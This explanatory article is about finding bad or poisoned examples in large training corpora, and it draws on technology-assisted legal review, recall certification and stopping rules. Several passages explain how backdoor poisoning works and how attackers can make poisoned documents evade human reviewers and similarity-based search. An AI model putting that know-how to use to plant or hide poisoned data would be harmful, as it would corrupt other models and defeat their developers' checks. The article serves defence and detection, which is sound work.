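# Expanding a small seed of known bad training examples to find the rest

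## The task, the measures and the kinds of bad example

A machine-learning model learns from a training corpus, a large collection of text, images or code. Large language models usually learn in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns general patterns from vast amounts of unlabelled data, much of it scraped from the public web. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a smaller collection suited to a particular task, such as answering questions. Bad examples can enter at either stage. A web crawler may collect illegal images or fake reviews, and an attacker may plant documents to change how the model behaves.

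Developers rarely learn of all such examples at once. More often they find a few, perhaps because an engineer traced a model's strange output back to a file. The rest are still in the corpus, which is too large to read in full. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) calls it impractical to inspect every sample at the scale that deep learning needs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, warns that detecting poisoned data in a large corpus may be very difficult even with automatic filters.

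Two older fields deal with much the same problem. Positive-unlabelled (PU) learning trains a classifier from some known members of a class and many unlabelled examples, with no known non-members. Technology-assisted review is used in lawsuits, where each side must hand over the relevant documents from collections too big to read. A model ranks the documents, people read those at the top, and a stopping rule fixed in advance determines when the search may end. Both fields use "positive" to mean a member of the class being sought, which here is a bad training example.

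### The task in numbers

A corpus holds N examples, of which R are bad. The searcher starts with a seed of s known bad examples and must find the other R − s without reading too much of the corpus or discarding too many good examples. N is known exactly and s is small. Most of the difficulty comes from not knowing R.

A finished search has split the corpus into flagged and unflagged examples. Each flagged example is either bad (a true positive) or good (a false positive), and each unflagged one is either bad (a false negative) or good (a true negative). With TP, FP and FN for the first three counts, Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, give the two standard measures:

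recall = TP / (TP + FN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall is the share of all bad examples that the search has found, and precision is the share of flagged examples that are really bad. The searcher can work out precision by checking the flagged examples. Recall is harder to work out because its denominator is R, the total number of bad examples, which the searcher doesn't know. Prevalence, called the class prior in PU learning, is R/N, the share of the corpus that is bad. The false-positive rate is the share of good examples that the search wrongly flags.

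Recall alone is a poor target, since flagging the whole corpus gives a recall of 100%. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, therefore pair it with the review burden, the share of the corpus that somebody must then examine. They treat the two kinds of error as unequal because a missed example is lost to every later stage, whereas a false positive only takes up some of a reviewer's time. But if the searcher deletes everything flagged without review, false positives also remove good examples from the corpus.

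### The common loop

Nearly every method for this task runs through the same five steps: represent, rank, review, update and stop.

A computer compares examples by their representations. Older systems represent an example by the words it contains. Newer ones mostly use an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes so that similar examples lie close together. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings drawn as arrows from the same origin. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Expanding the seed requires a representation in which bad examples resemble one another in whatever makes them bad, and an embedding may not provide this. For example, if the network groups texts by subject, a poisoned recipe will be close to other recipes, not to poisoned texts on other subjects.

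Ranking then orders the unreviewed examples by how likely they are to be bad. The simplest score is similarity to the seed. A trained classifier usually does better, but it needs good examples as well as bad ones, and the searcher starts with no verified good examples. When bad examples are rare, a random sample of unreviewed examples can be used as the good ones. Cormack and Grossman (2015), in *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, start from a single relevant document and in each round draw 100 random documents, which they label "not relevant" for that round only. If 1 document in 10,000 is relevant, a draw of 100 will include a relevant one only about 1% of the time.

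Next, a reviewer judges the top-ranked examples. The reviewer may be a person, a check against a list of digital fingerprints of known illegal files, or another model. *A Sequential Decision Framework for Evaluating LLM-Guided Search* (Huo, Parry and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as the reviewer and counts each of its judgements as one unit of reviewing effort, the same as a human's. All later steps treat the reviewer's verdicts as correct.

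The update step adds the newly reviewed examples to the known bad and known good ones, then retrains the model on the larger set to produce a new ranking. Repeating this can grow a seed of two or three into hundreds. Lawyers call this loop of ranking, reviewing and retraining continuous active learning when it runs until the search ends. A searcher can also get a new ranking without retraining. In the framework of Huo and colleagues, the searcher chooses at every point between reading further down an existing list and starting a new one, for instance with a new query. A new query can help when the bad examples fall into separate groups and the seed comes from only one of them.

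Deciding when to stop a search requires some knowledge of how many relevant documents remain to be found. Researchers who test search methods on fully labelled collections often let each method review R documents, or a multiple of R, where R is the number of relevant documents in the collection. Huo and colleagues point out that this allows fair comparisons but cannot serve as a stopping rule, because a real searcher does not know R.

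### What a reviewer can recognise

The loop depends on the review step, and how well review works depends on the kind of bad example.

Harmful content is the easiest kind of bad example to recognize. An image of abuse or instructions for building a weapon are harmful because of what they contain, so a reviewer can usually identify them by looking. Reviewers still disagree about borderline cases, as lawyers do about relevance, so a recall figure always depends on whose judgments it is measured against. A law firm's case study credited one review tool with 88% recall and another with 64%. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reject the comparison, partly because reviewers differ about which documents count.

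Deceptive text is harder to label. A fake hotel review may contain only ordinary praise. It is bad because the writer never stayed at the hotel, which the text does not reveal. Readers often cannot tell, so a reliable label has to come from outside the text, for example from booking records. A classifier may still detect differences in wording between true and false reviews, but training or checking it requires a set of reviews whose origin is certain.

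Attackers plant poisoned examples to make the trained model behave in a way they choose. Often they want a backdoor, which means the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase or a small square of white pixels, and then does what the attacker wants. The trigger has to be rare in ordinary use, or people would notice the backdoor. A few hundred poisoned documents can be enough to create a backdoor, so the ones a search misses may still be enough.

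Some poisoned examples are easy to see, such as a photograph of a dog labeled "cat". But attackers design their examples to blend in, and a careful attacker leaves the label correct and changes the pixels so slightly that people rarely notice. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned image collections, cites a test in which 48 professional annotators inspected the results of 16 attacks. They missed more than 86% of the poisoned images of this careful kind, which is close to chance. The figure may not carry over to text, where a trigger phrase followed by nonsense would be easier to spot than a subtly insecure line of code.

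If nobody can recognise a poisoned example by looking at it, the searcher has to identify it through a forensic investigation or by its effect on the model. Data attribution methods take the second approach, estimating how much each training example contributed to a given output. Both approaches take far more effort than looking at an example, so the searcher can check fewer examples.

### Why rank and review, and not just filter?

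It may seem simpler to train a good classifier, run it once over the corpus and delete whatever it flags. Suppose the corpus holds 1,000,000 documents, of which 100 are bad, and the classifier has 99% recall and a false-positive rate of only 1%. The result looks like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Good | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

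The classifier finds all but one of the bad documents, but its precision is 99/10,098, or just under 1%. Good documents are so much more common that the 1% of them wrongly flagged far outnumber the bad ones found. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson worked through the same numbers for a medical test that is 99% accurate and a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson was studying software that raises an alarm when somebody breaks into a computer, and concluded that the false-alarm rate limits such software far more than the detection rate does.

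How good would the classifier have to be? Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, a paper on predicting violent crime by defendants, writes precision in terms of the prevalence π and the likelihood ratio LR, which is recall divided by the false-positive rate:

precision = 1 / (1 + ((1 − π)/π) × (1/LR))

For half of the flags to be right, LR must be at least (1 − π)/π, which is 9,999 at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000. The classifier in the example has an LR of 99, so its false-positive rate would have to fall about a hundredfold, to roughly 0.01%, with no loss of recall. Rescaling its scores into better-calibrated probabilities would not help, as Pollanen proves, because the documents stay in the same order. A stricter threshold may raise precision, but it also lowers recall, and a searcher with a handful of known cases has little evidence for choosing one.

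The same classifier is quite useful for deciding which documents to read first. Someone reading at random finds one bad document in every 10,000, compared with about one in 102 among the flagged documents. A reviewer who reads all 10,098 flagged documents has read 1% of the corpus, found 99 of the 100 bad documents and deleted no good ones, provided the verdicts are right. In practice the reviewer starts with the highest scores, where bad documents should be most common, and doesn't have to set a threshold beforehand. The first verdicts then improve the ranking of the remaining documents.

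Review becomes less practical as the corpus grows. With a billion documents and the same false-positive rate, the classifier would flag about 10 million good ones, more than any team of people will read. A language model could review them instead, but it would also flag some good documents. If it too had 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and its mistakes were independent of the classifier's, it would flag 98 bad and 100 good documents from the table above, a precision of about 50%. Assuming independence is optimistic, because the two models may well find the same documents confusing. Deleting flagged documents without review is sometimes reasonable. A pretraining corpus can probably spare 1% of its documents if the errors are spread evenly, though less easily if they all fall on one dialect or subject.

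### How much has the search found?

To test recall, one could hide half of the known bad examples, run the search from the other half and count how many of the hidden ones it finds. This would work if the seed were a random sample of all the bad examples, which much of PU learning assumes under the name "selected completely at random" (SCAR). A seed that somebody found by accident is almost never a random sample. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, observe that known positives are often the ones that were easier to obtain or more obviously positive. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, describe the same pattern in medical records, where mild cases tend to go unrecorded because whether a sick person sees a doctor depends on how severe the symptoms are.

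In a training corpus, the known cases may be those that matched a keyword or caused a visible fault. Suppose 60 of the 100 bad documents contain a crude phrase and the other 40 make the same point politely. If a keyword filter found the seed, every seed document contains the phrase, and the search may find all 60 crude documents and none of the polite ones. In that case, a test that hides some seed documents and counts how many the search recovers will give 100% recall, when the true figure is 60%.

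A random sample from the corpus itself avoids this bias, but the estimate it gives is not a guarantee. In the table's example, a reviewer who has confirmed the 99 bad documents among those flagged might then read 3,000 random documents from the 989,902 that the classifier did not flag. Only one of those 989,902 is bad, so the sample will almost certainly contain no bad documents, and the best single estimate of recall will be 100%. But the rate of bad documents among those not flagged could still be as high as 0.1%, or nearly 1,000 missed documents. This limit comes from the exact binomial bound that Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari use, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n) at 95% confidence for a sample of size n with no bad documents. The sample therefore guarantees, with 95% confidence, a recall of only about 9%. Certified recall is a lower bound of this kind, which a stopping rule guarantees with a stated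 probability under stated assumptions.

Reading more of the flagged documents does not raise that figure. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove this by comparing two corpora that are identical except that every unflagged example in the second is bad. A reviewer who looks only at flagged examples sees the same thing in both, so any bound that is valid for both must allow for the second. Blair and Maron found the same problem in practice decades ago, in a test of document search. Legal teams searched until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but they had found about 20% on average. About 80% of what they retrieved was relevant, so the retrieved documents gave them no sign of how many they had missed.

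Searchers often estimate recall after each batch and stop the first time the estimate passes the target. Lewis and colleagues show that true recall at that point typically falls short of the target, because repeated checking makes it more likely that one estimate will be too high by chance. Labels that helped to design a search also cannot be reused to certify it. The guarantees of Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari require the searcher to fix the search before looking at the audit sample. A searcher who changes the method after a disappointing result needs new labels for the new version. Most of their guarantees also assume that the reviewer makes no mistakes, which is hard to ensure for fake reviews or images with a few altered pixels.

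## Document review in lawsuits: learning from each batch read

The search for documents in a lawsuit begins with a request for production, the opposing side's written description of what it wants. Lawyers call the search e-discovery when the files are digital. In one Irish case, the plaintiff gathered over 300 million documents. O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues tested two review tools on part of this collection in *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review*. They estimate that a reviewer can read about 300 documents a day, so one person would need about nine years without a day off to read a million.

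The usual shortcut was to search for keywords and have people read the matches, but keywords miss many relevant documents. In trials at the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), an annual workshop on search methods, keyword searches found on average 22% of the relevant documents in 2007 and 24% in 2008 (Grossman and Cormack, 2020, *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*). Continuous active learning replaces the keyword list with a ranking of the documents that improves as people read. Much of the evidence for it comes from Cormack, a computer scientist, and Grossman, a lawyer, who hold a trademark on its name and so have a stake in its success.

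### The loop as an algorithm

An early version of the method took 1,000 documents from a keyword search as its first training set and then worked through the collection in batches of 1,000. In 2015 Cormack and Grossman removed most of the choices that this left to the user. One of their reasons is peculiar to lawsuits: a lawyer who must hand documents to an opponent may not be very keen to find them all. The revised procedure runs as follows:

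1. Find one relevant document, or write an invented one from the description of the topic. This is the whole training set.
2. Set the batch size B to 1.
3. Draw 100 random documents and add them to the training set, labelled "not relevant".
4. Train a classifier on the training set.
5. Take the 100 random documents out again.
6. Review the B highest-scoring documents that nobody has read yet.
7. Add them to the training set with the reviewer's verdicts.
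8. Increase B by B/10, rounded up.
9. Go back to step 3, until the reviewer has found enough relevant documents.

The classifier is a support vector machine, which treats each document as a point in space and finds the boundary that best separates relevant points from irrelevant ones. A document's position depends on its words, with words that are rare in the collection counting for more. Because the 100 random documents change every round, a relevant document included by accident misleads the classifier only briefly. Cormack and Grossman also tried 1,000 random documents, which seemed to give worse results. They suspect that the larger samples were too similar to each other, and that some randomness helps the search reach different sides of a topic.

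The batch sizes start at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 11, then 13, 15, 17, 19, 21 and 24. After ten rounds the reviewer has read only 55 documents, and the batch first passes 100 in round 31, which brings the total to 990. Small early batches allow the classifier to be retrained after only a few verdicts, when it has the fewest examples to learn from. Keeping the batch at 1 would be too slow for a large collection, since the computer would have to rescore every unread document after each verdict. With 10% growth, a reviewer gets through 100,000 documents in fewer than 80 rounds.

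### Four rounds on twenty emails

Suppose a company faces a lawsuit over a leaking valve and has 20 emails, five of them relevant. The searcher starts from an invented email containing the words "valve" and "leak". To keep the arithmetic simple, this example uses a cruder classifier in place of the support vector machine. A word gains a point for every relevant email in the training set that contains it and loses a point for every irrelevant one. An email's score is the total for its words, and ties go to the lower-numbered email. Each round also draws three random emails as provisional negatives. In this example they always come from emails 8 to 19, which concern twelve unrelated matters and share no words with each other or with the rest. Bold marks the emails that the reviewer reads in each round.

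| Email | Words | Relevant? | Round 1 (B = 1) | Round 2 (B = 2) | Round 3 (B = 3) | Round 4 (B = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | valve, leak, gasket | Yes | **2** | | | |
| 2 | valve, invoice | No | 1 | **2** | | |
| 3 | leak, press | No | 1 | **2** | | |
| 4 | valve, invoice | No | 1 | 2 | **0** | |
| 5 | gasket, crack | Yes | 0 | 1 | **1** | |
| 6 | gasket, bolt | Yes | 0 | 1 | **1** | |
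| 7 | crack, photo | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | **1** |
| 8–19 | unrelated | No | 0 or less | 0 or less | 0 or less | **0** (three read) |
| 20 | drip, floor | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Emails 5 and 6 share no words with the seed. The search finds them because email 1 introduced the word "gasket", and it finds email 7 because email 5 introduced "crack". Rejecting irrelevant emails also helps. Once the reviewer rejects one invoice, the other's score falls from 2 to 0.

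Email 20 is just as relevant, but its writer called the leak a drip, and nothing connects it to the others. In round 5 the reviewer would read five more unrelated emails and might reasonably stop there, with a recall of 80% and no sign of what was missing.

*Continuous Active Learning for TAR* (Grossman and Cormack, 2016) describes a search of 290,099 emails from Jeb Bush's time as governor of Florida. The goal is to find every email about Apple, the computer company, starting from the query "apple". An early relevant email contains the word "TechNet", which raises the ranking of an irrelevant email about broadband until the reviewer rejects it. After 70 relevant and 38 irrelevant emails, the system offers one about school technology that never mentions Apple. If the reviewer accepts it, the system will offer more emails about school technology, so accepting a borderline email widens the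 search.

### Which documents should people read?

Continuous active learning always sends the reviewer the documents most likely to be relevant. *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2014) compared it with two other protocols then on the market. In simple active learning, people label the documents the classifier is least certain about until training stops, then read everything the finished classifier ranks highly. Simple passive learning differs only in training on documents chosen at random or by the operator. The main version in the paper used random selection.

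Cormack and Grossman used eight review tasks, four from TREC and four from actual legal matters. They simulated the reviewer with stored verdicts from earlier reviews. These verdicts contained mistakes, and recall was measured against a separate, more careful set of judgments. All three protocols used the same classifier and batches of 1,000 documents. The table gives the number of documents, in thousands, that people had to read to reach 75% recall, including those read for training. With both simple protocols, the user has to decide when to stop training. The figures assume the best possible choice, which a real user could make only with hindsight.

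| Task | Collection size | Prevalence | Continuous active | Simple active | Simple passive | Continuous active, random seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | 723,537 | 0.34% | 6 | 7 | 56 | 6 |
| 202 | 723,537 | 1.31% | 11 | 12 | 26 | 12 |
| 203 | 723,537 | 0.25% | 6 | 6 | 99 | 637 |
| 207 | 723,537 | 1.22% | 11 | 13 | 35 | 12 |
| A | 1,118,116 | 0.36% | 11 | 12 | 85 | 15 |
| B | 409,277 | 1.52% | 8 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
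| C | 293,549 | 0.48% | 4 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| D | 405,796 | 3.92% | 18 | 18 | 37 | 19 |

Continuous active learning beat random training on every task, by a factor of 16 on task 203. Its lead over simple active learning looks small only because the comparison used hindsight to choose when simple active learning stopped training. On task 201, simple active learning needed 7,000 documents to reach 75% recall if training stopped at 5,000, but 237,000 if it stopped at 2,000. Finding the remaining documents is harder, since the rate of new finds dropped noticeably at about 70% recall and progress was very slow between 80% and 100%.

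The last column shows the results when the first 1,000 documents were drawn at random instead of found by keyword search. This made little difference on seven tasks. On task 203, the random draw contained only two relevant documents, the search made little progress, and people would have had to read 88% of the collection. The keyword searches that did better were quick and crude. For a request about fantasy football, the query was "football" or the name of one employee.

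Bays and Hazam (2016), who write for the side that requests documents, warn in *Technology-Assisted Review* that a hand-picked seed can bias the search towards documents like itself, and suggest adding random documents to the training set. Cormack and Grossman reply that random samples are also biased, towards common types. In their example, a collection has a million emails and 100,000 spreadsheets, and 1% of each are relevant. A random sample of 1,100 documents would contain about ten relevant emails but perhaps no relevant spreadsheet, and a classifier trained on it might treat every spreadsheet as irrelevant. Cormack and Grossman also find it hard to imagine a seed's bias lasting through continuous active learning. That is plausible when chains of shared words link the relevant documents, as they do for emails 1 to 7 above, but not for email 20.

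The single-seed version needed even less reading. On the four TREC tasks it reached 75% recall after 2,400 to 8,300 documents when a search supplied the seed, compared with 3,400 to 9,400 for an improved version of the older method. Cormack and Grossman then ran it on 103 subjects in a collection of 804,401 Reuters news stories and on 100 further TREC topics. It made little difference whether the seed was a random relevant document, the top search result or an invented text; chance variation between runs mattered more. On a few topics, usually ones with few relevant documents, the method found almost nothing beyond the seed.

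Most of these tests reused old relevance judgments, but O'Halloran and colleagues, who include Cormack and Grossman, had ten Irish barristers review 169,000 documents from a live case with continuous active learning and with a leading commercial tool. The commercial tool filled only 70% of each batch with top-ranked documents and the rest with uncertain or random ones. The barristers aimed to stop when fewer than 5% of documents were relevant in three consecutive batches of 200. On the six requests where the team measured recall for both tools, recall was 56% to 93% with continuous active learning and 24% to 69% with the commercial tool. The tools also used different classifiers, so the batch mix may explain only part of the gap.

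### Reviewers miss documents too

After a ranking puts a relevant document in front of a reviewer, the reviewer still has to recognise it as relevant. Grossman and Cormack cite a 2011 study in which human reviewers correctly labelled an average of 59% of relevant documents, with individual results from 25% to 80%, and a 2010 study that found about 50%. Overall recall is the product of the recall at each stage, so if keywords keep 70% of the relevant documents, the ranking finds 70% of those, and reviewers recognise 70% of the relevant documents they see, it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%.

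Some of this is carelessness and some is disagreement. A common measure of agreement is overlap, the number of documents that two reviewers both call relevant divided by the number that at least one does. In earlier studies that Cormack and Grossman collected in 2026, professional reviewers had an overlap of 0.16 to 0.35. Even a single expert judging the same documents at different times had an overlap of only 0.60 to 0.81 between the two sets of judgments.

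The disputed recall figures of 88% and 64% come from a case study that tested whether a language model could do the reading. The law firm Redgrave published it in June 2026, using 45,004 documents from opioid litigation. Keeling's *Results Are In* summarises it on the website of Relativity, which sells both tools involved. One lawyer spent about 18 hours writing and testing instructions for a language model, which then labelled every document. A team of 24 people spent 1,123 hours on an ordinary review with active learning. An expert's reading of a random 1,000 documents put recall at 88% for the language model and 64% for the team. Their precision was 29% and 39%, respectively.

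Cormack and Grossman showed that much of the difference in recall came from the junior reviewers' decisions, because the team's figure for the ranking counts only documents that the ranking put forward and the reviewers then accepted. When Cormack and Grossman applied the same decisions to the language model's output, its recall fell to 59.5%. Without those decisions, the ranking's recall rose to 97.2%. That figure is less impressive because the ranking had put forward 34,409 documents, about three quarters of the collection, while the language model flagged roughly a fifth. A fairer comparison is with a variant of continuous active learning that Cormack and Grossman trained on 2,000 of the reviewers' decisions. It roughly matched the language model's recall and precision, and took eight seconds to train and run once the documents were in numerical form.

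The expert also made mistakes. He changed 10 of his verdicts to relevant after seeing the language model's reasons for 151 documents on which they had disagreed. Cameron points out in *Gen AI TAR* that either the expert had missed at least 10 of 83 relevant documents, or the model's reasons had led him to mark some irrelevant ones as relevant. No second expert checked which was true. The study still shows that a language model can apply a difficult legal definition about as well as a team of junior lawyers, with a small fraction of the labour. Someone with millions of candidate training examples to check needs a reviewer like that.

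### What courts accept

The first court decision to approve such a method was *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe et al* (Peck, 2012), written by Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York. The case was a sex discrimination suit against an advertising group with about three million emails to search. Both sides had agreed to use computer-assisted review but disagreed on the details. The plaintiffs objected that the defendant's lawyers could not certify the result as complete. Peck answered that no lawyer could honestly do so with any search method in a case of that size, and that the federal rules "do not require perfection". Lawyers must certify that something is "complete and correct" only for the initial disclosures that each side makes unprompted. For later requests, a lawyer certifies after a reasonable inquiry that the response is neither unreasonable nor unduly burdensome.

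But the defendant could not decide for itself how much effort was reasonable. It had proposed to review only the 40,000 top-ranked documents, at an estimated cost of $200,000. Peck refused to set a cut-off before anyone knew how many relevant documents would fall below it.

Three years later, in *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale, S.A. et al*, Peck (2015) called it settled law that courts will let a party use technology-assisted review on its own documents if it wants to. He added that courts should not hold the technology to a higher standard than keywords or manual review, and that the choice of seed matters much less under continuous active learning. Courts in Ireland, England and Australia have also approved technology-assisted review. But according to Bays and Hazam, American courts had set no minimum recall by 2016, and in one case that year a court declined to force an unwilling party to use the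 technology.

The law on language models is less developed. Quinn Emanuel's *The Evolving Landscape of AI in Defensive Document Discovery* (2026) describes them as already in regular use for reviewing and producing documents. McQuillen and McCann's *AI and the evolution of document review and production* (2026) still recommends continuous active learning when a court or regulator has to approve the method, because courts have not yet developed standards for judging the newer tools.

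### From lawsuits to training data

In legal review, the amount of reading depends mainly on the number of relevant documents, not on the size of the collection, and this should carry over well to finding bad training examples. Task 203 had 1,826 relevant documents among 723,537, and people reached 75% recall by reading about 6,000. If a ranking separated bad training examples as cleanly, finding 1,000 of them in a billion documents might also require judging only several thousand, although a computer would have to score the whole corpus repeatedly. This estimate is optimistic because a larger corpus contains more harmless documents that resemble the bad ones.

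Low prevalence is a bigger problem. The rarest topic in the 2014 comparison made up 1 document in 400, whereas a few hundred poisoned documents in a web-scale corpus could be fewer than one in a million. The single-seed method can start from one known case, but it tended to fail on topics with few relevant documents. Cormack and Grossman consider these failures harmless because the user can see that the search has found almost nothing and tries another seed. A lawyer can recognize such a failure because the lawsuit gives reason to expect more documents, but someone looking for poisoned examples cannot tell whether the method has failed or the corpus is clean.

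Reviewers may also miss much more than they do in legal work. The stored verdicts in the 2014 comparison correctly marked at least 84% of the relevant documents, whereas the annotators in the image test that Han and colleagues cite missed more than 86% of the carefully poisoned images. With reviewers like those annotators, even a perfect ranking would give a recall below 14%. Recall would probably be even lower in practice, because each poisoned image that a reviewer passes as clean becomes a negative training example and lowers the ranking of similar images.

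The people who wrote the documents in these lawsuits also had little reason to hide from a classifier. Most were writing to colleagues, and they reused the same names, projects and phrases, which lets the search move from one document to the next. An attacker who knows about the method can make every poisoned document like email 20, sharing nothing with the others that the classifier can detect.

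Finally, missed documents matter for different reasons in a lawsuit and in training data. Peck observed that missing a few documents might not matter if they added nothing to the case, whereas missing a single highly relevant one might require more training or another search. A backdoor works through repetition, so even poisoned documents that add nothing new do harm. A recall of 75%, which many lawyers would consider good, may leave enough of them for the backdoor to work.

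## Knowing when to stop: rules that certify recall

The ranking loop puts the most promising documents first, but it does not show when to stop reading. The barristers in the Irish test stopped after three batches in a row with few relevant documents. Lewis and colleagues call such a rule a heuristic, because it relies on patterns seen in earlier searches. A certification rule instead uses a random sample to certify that recall has reached a target. The difference can matter legally, because courts have sanctioned parties for missing a recall target they had stated.

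Lewis and colleagues found only one earlier rule for continuous review whose guarantee held, and it worked for a single recall target. Their own rule works for any recall target and any confidence level. The reading order can come from a classifier, a keyword search or a colleague's tip, as long as it is chosen without knowledge of the sample.

### Finding every document in a hidden sample

In the simplest version, a reviewer reads random documents from the corpus until they find n positives. The search then runs as usual, without access to those labels, and stops once it has found all n.

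Suppose the corpus holds 1,000 positives and the target recall is 80%. Imagine running the search to the very end and numbering the positives in the order it reaches them. Recall hits 80% at positive number 800, so the search stops too early only if all n hidden positives are among the first 799. Each has a chance of just under 80% of being there, because the sample is random, and the chance that all of them are is less than 0.8 to the power n. For any target t:

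probability of stopping with recall below t ≤ tⁿ

For 95% confidence, tⁿ must be no more than 0.05, which means n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln t.

| Target recall | Positives needed | Chance of stopping too early, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 9 | 4.0% |
| 80% | 14 | 4.4% |
| 90% | 29 | 4.7% |
| 95% | 59 | 4.8% |
| 99% | 299 | 5.0% |

These numbers are the same whatever the size of the collection, but the number of documents that must be read to find the sample depends on the prevalence. On average, it is n divided by the prevalence. The 95% describes the procedure as a whole, meaning that if many searchers each drew their own sample, at least 95% of them would stop at or above the target.

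Lewis and colleagues accept one earlier rule as valid, the target method. Cormack and Grossman, in *Engineering Quality and Reliability in Technology-Assisted Review* (2016), fixed n at ten and proved that this gives 70% recall with 95% confidence. Their proof used a cautious approximation. The table shows that nine positives are enough for 70% and that ten support a target of 74%.

Cormack and Grossman simulated the method on 555 topics from eight test collections. On seven collections, 96% to 100% of topics reached 70% recall. On the eighth, only 89% of 249 topics did. Chance is an unlikely explanation with that many topics, so the simulation there may have violated a condition of the proof. Mean recall was between 88% and 94%, close to the 91% that theory predicts, because the last of ten random positives lies, on average, 10/11 of the way through all the positives.

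### Leaving a few behind

A rule that requires finding every hidden positive can't stop the search until it reaches the hardest one to find. If the sample includes a document like email 20 in the valve example, which shares no words with the others, the search may have to cover nearly everything. A labelling mistake can have the same effect, since an irrelevant document wrongly marked positive may rank at the very bottom.

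The full rule of Lewis and colleagues draws a larger sample and allows some misses. The search stops when it reaches the j-th of n hidden positives. It stops too early only if at least j of them come before the point where recall reaches t. Each does so with probability at most t, so the number that do, X, is at worst binomial. The searcher picks the smallest j for which

P(X ≥ j) = Σ C(n, k) tᵏ (1 − t)ⁿ⁻ᵏ ≤ 0.05, summing from k = j to n

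where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. When j equals n, the only term left is tⁿ. With 22 positives and a target of 80%, the chance that at least 21 come before the 80% point is 22 × 0.8²¹ × 0.2 + 0.8²², or 4.8%, so the search may stop at the 21st. With 21 positives, stopping at the 20th would carry a risk of 5.8%, so the search must find all 21.

Strictly, sampling documents without replacement requires the hypergeometric distribution, which depends on the unknown total number of positives. Lewis and colleagues show that the binomial is a safe substitute for recall targets above 50%, because it never gives a smaller j than the hypergeometric does.

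Every row below has the same guarantee of 80% recall with 95% confidence. The last column is the average recall at the stopping point, j/(n + 1).

| Hidden positives (n) | Stop at (j) | Misses allowed | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 0 | 93% |
| 22 | 21 | 1 | 91% |
| 30 | 28 | 2 | 90% |
| 50 | 45 | 5 | 88% |
| 158 | 135 | 23 | 85% |
| 457 | 380 | 77 | 83% |

A larger sample lets the search stop sooner with the same guarantee, except at some sizes. Between 23 and 29 positives, the rule still allows only one miss, so each extra positive takes more work to find and also delays the stopping point.

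### When a larger sample costs less

Stopping sooner reduces the reading because the last positives are far apart in the ranking. Lewis and colleagues measured the effect on about 161,000 Reuters news stories, with nine subject categories and 100 random samples of each size. They counted every document someone had to read, including those read to build the sample.

In one category that was hard to classify, about 3% of the stories were positive. With 14 hidden positives, the worst of the 100 searches required 152,324 readings, nearly the whole collection. Using 129 hidden positives minimized the readings needed in the worst case, even though finding that many takes about 4,300 random readings. In another category, the worst case required 14 times as many readings with 14 hidden positives as with 30.

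For the Algeria category, by contrast, the smallest sample required the least reading. Only 0.24% of stories were positive, so each hidden positive required about 410 wasted readings. The ranking also found every positive within 6,400 documents, so stopping early could save little. Poisoned documents are likely to be rarer than stories about Algeria, in which case sampling would make up a far larger share of the reading.

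### Stopping at the first good estimate

Searchers who stop the first time a recall estimate reaches the target tend to fall short of it. With ten hidden positives and a target of 80%, a searcher who estimates recall as the share of them found so far stops at the eighth. By the binomial formula, the probability that at least eight of the ten are found before recall reaches 80% is 68%, so about two searches in three would stop short. Average recall would be 8/11, or 73%. Even waiting for all ten would certify only 74%.

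The errors do not cancel out, because the search ends on an estimate that is too high if the hidden positives happen to turn up early, but continues if they turn up late. The certification rule accounts for this by using the probability that the stopping point itself comes too early. The searcher can therefore check after every document without weakening the guarantee, provided that n and j stay fixed.

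### Sampling the discarded documents

Another common practice is to stop on a heuristic and then draw a random sample from the unread documents. This is called an elusion test, because "elusion" is the legal term for the share of unread documents that are relevant. In the strictest form of the test, the search passes only if the sample contains no relevant documents.

A traditional sample size is 2,399 documents, which estimates elusion to within two percentage points at 95% confidence. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (Yang, Lewis and Frieder, 2021) describes an "odd fixation" on this number among lawyers. Two percentage points of a million unread documents is 20,000, so the estimate is of little use when relevant documents are rare. If the sample contains no relevant documents, the upper limit on elusion is tighter, at about 0.125%, or 1,186 of 950,000 unread documents.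 A searcher who has found 10,000 relevant documents can then claim a recall of at least 89%, but one who has found only about 100, as with the classifier that found 99 bad documents, can claim very little.

A single elusion test, planned in advance, is valid. But lawyers often respond to a failed test by adding the sample to the training set, continuing the review and testing again. Each new test gives an inadequate search another chance to pass by luck, so repeated testing has the same flaw as stopping at the first good estimate. If recall stayed too low throughout and each test had a 5% chance of passing anyway, the chance of at least one pass in ten tests would be about 40%.

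### Judging by the rate of new finds

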